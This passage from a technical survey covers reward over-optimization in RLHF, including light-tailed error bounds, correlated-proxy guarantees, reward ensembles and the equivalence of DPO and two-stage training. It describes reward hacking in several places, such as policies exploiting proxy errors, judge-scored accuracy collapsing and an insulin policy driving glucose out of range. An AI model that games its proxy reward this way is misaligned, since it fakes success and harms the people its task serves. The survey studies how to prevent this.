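Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

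They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly, because random samples seldom include the most extreme answers. Llama was so unlikely to write the highest-scoring sequence they found that raising its probability to 1% would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and increase the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, Llama could instead give only the best of every 630,000 or so ordinary answers, which would increase the reward far more.

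This is reassuring about these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The tests also measured the tails of the scores, whereas the theorem concerns the tails of the errors. The two are usually similar, but they can differ.

### Over-optimization curves

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators and supplied the preferences used to train proxy models. As the KL divergence grew, the gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, the same form as the bound σ√(2·KL), and then levelled off or fell.

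If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward, the theorem above rules out such a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that the features a policy exploits to get a high score also make its answers worse.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the measurement with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of preference comparisons up to 300,000. They found that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

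They derive it from a model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share p of all answers relevant. The gain of any method is then at most

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K is the light-tail bound. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of the compared answers. The expected maximum of many normal variables grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

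If pM is 300, for example, the data allow a gain of at most 3.6σ. Ten times as much data raises this maximum by 17%, to 4.2σ. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so that ten times as many comparisons would justify raising it by about 2.3. The formula describes where gains level off, but does not predict how far the true reward falls if a developer goes beyond that point.

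Whether a KL penalty helps depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on the GSM8K math problems. When another language model judged the answers, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. When a program checked the answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it. Several recent training recipes have dropped the penalty for rewards that a program computes.

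Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing the size of the training gradient instead, which steers the policy towards regions where small changes barely affect the score. They argue that if the true reward changes smoothly, a sharp peak in the proxy must be an error. The method reached 67.8% with the judge and 56.2% with the program. Their proof covers continuous actions but not text, and the method does not protect against errors that raise the score evenly over a wide region.

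They also tested replacing the reference policy with the current one at regular intervals. In theory this is the same as weakening the penalty, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so the best policy after i rounds is the one a penalty of β/i would give in a single round. In practice, no fixed β matched the resets on a summarization task, so the optimum alone doesn't determine how well a penalty works.

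### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The bounds so far depend on the size of the reward model's error. Laidlaw and colleagues instead start from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if this correlation is r > 0 over the states and actions that the starting policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount.

Let g be the new policy's gain in average proxy reward over the starting policy, and let G be its gain in true reward. Both are in units of the standard deviation of that reward under the starting policy. Then

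G ≥ (1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit frequencies. The new policy must also never take an action in a state where the starting policy never takes it. The proof has three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy, and let D be the proxy minus r times the true reward. D has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r × r = 1 − r².
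2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average of D by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²).
3. The average of D rises by exactly g − rG. Rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose r is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and the new policy keeps only the half of the starting policy's answers with the highest proxy rewards. Each of these becomes twice as likely, so χ² is 1. If the proxy reward has a normal distribution, g is 0.80 and the guaranteed gain is (0.80 − 0.60)/0.8, or 0.25. Stricter selection gives:

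| Share of answers kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.16 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.75 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee holds only up to about the best tenth. This supports the common objection that the method only helps when the starting policy is already capable. If a policy needs to do something the starting policy almost never does, its chi-squared divergence will be very large, whether the new behaviour is a hack or a real improvement.

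Laidlaw and colleagues accept part of this. They construct tasks in which some policy improves on the starting policy under both the proxy and the true reward, yet the bound is never above 0. But the bound is 0 for the starting policy, so a policy that maximizes the bound can't have a lower true reward than the starting policy.

They also prove that penalizing differences in the *actions* a policy takes in each state, as most KL penalties do, cannot give this guarantee. Suppose a robot leaves a safe room with probability 0.001 per step and never returns. With γ at 0.999, it spends half its discounted time outside. Doubling the probability to 0.002 produces an average KL divergence below 0.0004 per step, but raises the share of discounted time spent outside to two thirds. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that answers a single prompt, but they can differ for agents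 that use tools or hold longer conversations.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the true reward at the best penalty weight for each method:

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
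| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions similar to the starting policy's but pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on visits (−48.9) did nearly as well on this task as the chi-squared penalty, so most of the improvement came from penalizing visits rather than from using chi-squared. For the language model, results differed less between the two penalties than between runs with the KL penalty.

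These results overstate how well all the penalties would work for a designer who doesn't know the true reward, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the weights.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward that is still r-correlated with the proxy. In the same units as before, they find that the worst possible gain is

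rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

This follows from writing the rescaled true reward as r times the rescaled proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a variable W that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first term contributes rg. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the squared changes in the averages of the rescaled proxy and W add up to at most χ². The proxy's squared change is g², so the average of W can fall by at most √(χ² − g²).

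For the policy that keeps the best half of the answers, the guarantee rises from 0.25 to 0.28. However, both bounds are positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). The worst-case method therefore gives a more accurate guarantee but does not prove that any additional policy is an improvement.

Liu and colleagues tested it in the same five environments, where it had higher worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Part of the difference came from estimating the divergence better. The original method trains a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart, and with too little training this network failed to penalize some behaviour that the starting policy never shows. Training the network for longer also improved the original method.

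A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time in the traffic simulator. This rules out implausible rewards and lets the designer see which features the policy is most likely to neglect. The variant's advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature missing from the list. Both versions need a value for r, and Liu and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case reward. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing.

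### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also reduce the errors themselves by training several reward models, called a *reward ensemble*, and averaging their scores. Suppose ten reward models each overrate a different rare answer by 1. Their average overrates each of these answers by only 0.1. The chatbot's bad answer would then score 0.1 and a good one 0.9, so even a very weak penalty would keep the policy from choosing the bad one.

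Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version. If the reward models are independent draws from the same training process and their errors average to 0 on every answer, then as the number of models n grows, the policy trained on the ensemble achieves a true reward approaching that of a policy trained on the true reward with the same β. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

In the worst case, the constant in this bound grows as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute value of the reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion, so the theorem doesn't show that a practical number of models is enough.

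Averaging reward models does not remove an error they all share. If all ten overrate the same answer by 1, so does their average, and the policy converges to the one that scores highest under that flawed average. Reward models often share errors because developers tend to fine-tune them from the same base model. In Liu and colleagues' language-model experiment, an ensemble raised the true reward only slightly above the starting policy's, and its worst-case reward was lower than that of their own method. They suggest combining the two by using the ensemble's score as the proxy.

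## Fine-tuning directly on preferences

RLHF has two stages: fitting a reward model, then training the language model against it under a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged them into one. The method, DPO, adjusts the language model until its own probabilities predict the annotators' choices. Under some conditions, this gives exactly the policy the two stages would have given.

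### From the best policy back to the reward

The derivation takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β and solves it for the reward. It assumes that annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward difference is multiplied by 1.

1. For a given prompt, the best policy π* satisfies r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, where Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer.
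2. An annotator's choice between A and B depends only on r(A) − r(B), so β log Z cancels. The probability of preferring A is σ(β log(π*(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π*(B)/π₀(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
3. This expression contains no reward. Developers can therefore put the policy π that they are training in place of π*, and make the observed choices as probable as possible.

If w is the answer the annotator preferred and l the other one, the DPO loss is the average over all comparisons of

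−log σ(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l))).

The quantity β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the policy's *implicit reward* for the answer y. Each training step raises the probability of w relative to l, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and β is 0.5. Annotators prefer A 73% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 1, which requires A to be e² times as likely as B. The policy then gives A 88% of the time. Two-stage training reaches the same 88% because it multiplies A's odds by exp(1/0.5) = e².

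### When the two methods share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues group rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, since such rewards predict the same choices and have the same best policy. They prove that if β is positive and the reference policy gives every answer some positive probability, each group contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π₀). Subtracting β log Z from any reward in the group produces it. In the example, rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.28 and −0.72. No other reward in the group has this form, because adding a nonzero constant to an implicit reward multiplies every probability by the same factor, so the probabilities would no longer sum to 1.

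Searching over policies is therefore the same as searching over rewards, and DPO finds the best policy for the true reward under three conditions:

- The annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The language model can represent the best policy.
- The comparisons cover all the answers, and there are enough of them to reveal the true preference probabilities.

The two methods can agree even when the first condition fails. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) proves that they have the same optimum whenever some finite reward fits the comparisons best. If annotators disagree in ways that make the fitted reward follow the Borda count, DPO makes the same mistake as maximizing that reward.

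The policy at the shared optimum can also fail to prefer what people prefer. Suppose the reference policy gives the better answer A only 1% of the time. With the same gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives A about 7% of the time and B the other 93%. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equivalence holds only if the best policy under the penalty prefers the answers people prefer, and that this assumption often fails. The paper's remedy is to add constraints to the training objective. In this example, though, exact two-stage training also gives A only 7% of the time, so the cause is the penalty rather than DPO.

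### A policy that cannot express the reward

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't represent every policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then selects, from the implicit rewards the model can represent, the one whose predictions come closest to the annotators' choices. The fit weights each pair by how often annotators compared it, and the result can depend heavily on those weights.

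In their example, three answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Raising B's probability therefore always lowers A's. If almost all the comparisons are between B and C, DPO matches B's advantage of 1 over C by setting θ to 1/β, and A loses out. With β = 1, the policies are:

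| Policy | A | B | C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly B–C comparisons | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, mostly A–B comparisons | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Two-stage training | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

DPO can thus produce a policy that performs worse than the reference policy, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. Two-stage training can't do this if its reward model is accurate, because it can always keep the reference policy. With unlimited data, even a tiny share of comparisons involving A is enough to learn A's reward.

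*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proved that methods like DPO converge to the best policy if and only if the data satisfy a global coverage condition. Gopalan and colleagues point out that their example has excellent coverage, since every answer has probability 1/3, so coverage is not sufficient when the policy class is too small.

AuxDPO, the proposed fix, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the data. A constraint lets these numbers absorb only the part of the reward that doesn't affect the best small change to the policy. In the example, AuxDPO can add 1.5 to both A and B. With θ = −0.5, the fitted rewards are then exactly 2, 1 and 0, whatever the mix of comparisons. This policy gives A 51% of the time, compared with 66% for two-stage training, because the two solutions agree only when β is large.

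They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from the benchmark itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. They didn't run two-stage training, so these results don't show how much of two-stage training's advantage AuxDPO recovers.

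A reward model can also be too limited to express the true reward, and two-stage training then inherits its errors. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that either two-stage training or DPO can do better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited. If the two models are limited in the same way, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training can beat both methods. The paper also constructs a problem with a sparse true reward in which two-stage training needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

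### Ten comparisons out of ten

Suppose annotators compare A with B ten times and choose A every time. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Training pushes B's probability towards 0 whatever β is, so the KL penalty has no effect on the final policy. Annotators can be unanimous by chance. If they prefer A 80% of the time, they have an 11% chance of choosing it in all ten comparisons. When each pair appears only once in the data, every result is unanimous.

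An ideal reward model would have the same infinite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage training is less affected in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their alternative, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), maximizes the policy's average win rate against the answers in the data, minus the KL penalty. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty always counts. For a pair of answers, the IPO loss is

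(log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) − 1/(2β))²,

which gives the policy a finite gap to aim for. If the reference policy is evenly split between A and B, and annotators always choose A, IPO gives A with probability σ(1/(2β)). This is 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, whereas DPO gives A every time at both settings.

In a small test, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared three answers in pairs, once per pair, and one answer won both its comparisons. At every β they tried, DPO converged to always giving that answer. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was high.

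Unlike DPO, IPO optimizes for win rate. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the answer with the highest true reward also has the highest win rate. But an answer that is better by 5 has almost the same win rate as one that is better by 10, so IPO's objective can misrank policies that mix good and bad answers.

A finite gap can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the IPO loss can be zero while the policy still prefers the losing answer, if the reference policy favoured that answer strongly enough. For example, if the reference policy gives the winning answer a probability of 1% and β is 0.5, the loss on the pair reaches zero when the trained policy gives that answer a probability of only 2.7%.

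### Answers missing from the data

Both losses depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of two compared answers. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, but annotators never compare C with anything. If the best ratio of A to B is 7.4, a policy that gives A 88% of the time and B 12% has the lowest possible loss. So does a policy that gives A 0.88% of the time, B 0.12% and C 99%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution when the data cover the same answers as the reference policy. They use a similar example to show that uniqueness can fail otherwise. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that real data almost never contain enough comparisons to prevent this.

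Two-stage training applies the KL penalty to answers the policy itself generates, so the penalty also covers answers outside the preference data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves that every policy two-stage training can arrive at also minimizes the DPO loss, but that other policies minimize it too. For instance, if the reference policy never gives answer C, any policy that does has an infinite KL divergence from it, so two-stage training rules that policy out. If the preference data does not include C, the DPO loss allows such a policy unless developers exclude it separately.

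*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that reinforcement learning with fresh samples can converge to the best policy under a weaker, partial coverage condition. Its hybrid method keeps the DPO loss for the comparisons and adds a KL penalty measured on new answers from the policy, which need no labels. But fresh samples don't correct the reward model's errors.

### A chi-squared penalty in one line

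*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can be too weak even when the fitted reward is as good as the data allow. In its example, the reference policy gives a plain answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two rare answers, X and Y, with probability 0.005 each. The developers know that one of these is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. All other answers are worth 0. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither X nor Y appears in the data. Suppose neither does, and the fitted reward assigns 1 to Y and 0 to X when the true values are the reverse.

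The best available choice is the plain answer, which the data cover well. DPO can instead shift nearly all its probability to Y. Their method, *χ²-preference optimization* (χPO), avoids this by replacing log(π/π₀) in the DPO loss with

π/π₀ + log(π/π₀),

and limiting how large the resulting gaps can get. The true rewards in the example are:

| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
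| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.47 |

With a strong penalty, χPO is more conservative and does slightly worse than DPO. With a weak penalty, DPO falls below the reference policy's 0.26, while χPO stays close to 0.5. At β = 0.05, DPO also lowers the probability of every answer in the data, including the ones annotators preferred, a pattern several groups have seen in practice. Two-stage training with the same fitted reward and KL penalty would fail in the same way.

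The new term corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The chi-squared part limits how much more likely an answer can become. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. At R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is roughly 21 with the chi-squared penalty and 485 million without it. The KL part keeps every probability above 0, which the derivation needs in order to recover the reward from the policy. A chi-squared penalty alone can set probabilities to exactly 0, which makes that recovery impossible.

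The guarantee compares χPO with any other policy, whose coverage coefficient is C. With n comparisons and the right β, the regret relative to that policy is at most a constant times √(C/n), leaving out factors for the range of the reward and the size of the policy class. The proof has three steps:

1. The χPO policy maximizes its own implicit reward minus the two penalties, just as a DPO policy does with KL alone.
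2. By the earlier coverage bound, the implicit reward's average error on the policy's answers is at most about ε√C′, where ε² is its mean squared error on the data and C′ is the policy's own coverage coefficient.
3. The chi-squared penalty subtracts about βC′. The difference ε√C′ − βC′ is never more than ε²/(4β), however large C′ is, so poor coverage of the trained policy no longer matters.

The penalty on the comparison policy is about βC, so β must not be too large. The ideal β depends on C, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues don't know how to choose it from data. Choosing β without considering C still gives a bound, but it grows with C instead of √C.

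They assume Bradley–Terry annotators and a policy class that contains the best policy under the combined penalty. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the one-parameter policy of Gopalan and colleagues. They also prove that without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

One experiment compared χPO with DPO by training Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline. At a standard setting (β = 0.05, one pass through the data), χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. At β = 0.005, DPO won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed above 50%. χPO's main benefit is therefore robustness to a badly chosen β or too much training.

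### Direct and two-stage training in practice

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two-stage training on the same summarization task, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The second stage used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and preferred PPO's to human-written ones 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had used in training, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

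In another task, the models had to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. PPO must therefore have failed to reach the optimum of its objective. The result favours DPO as a training procedure, but the experiment doesn't test what happens when the conditions of the equivalence theorem fail.

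*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) examined one of those failures, the inaccuracy of the fitted reward on new answers, by comparing the implicit reward of a DPO policy with a separate preference model. On answers that the policy had generated, the separate model was more accurate, and its predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones. Iterative DPO makes use of this. In each round, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, the separate model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. Developers who do this are again first fitting a model of human preferences and then optimizing against it, so that model's errors matter as they do in two-stage training.
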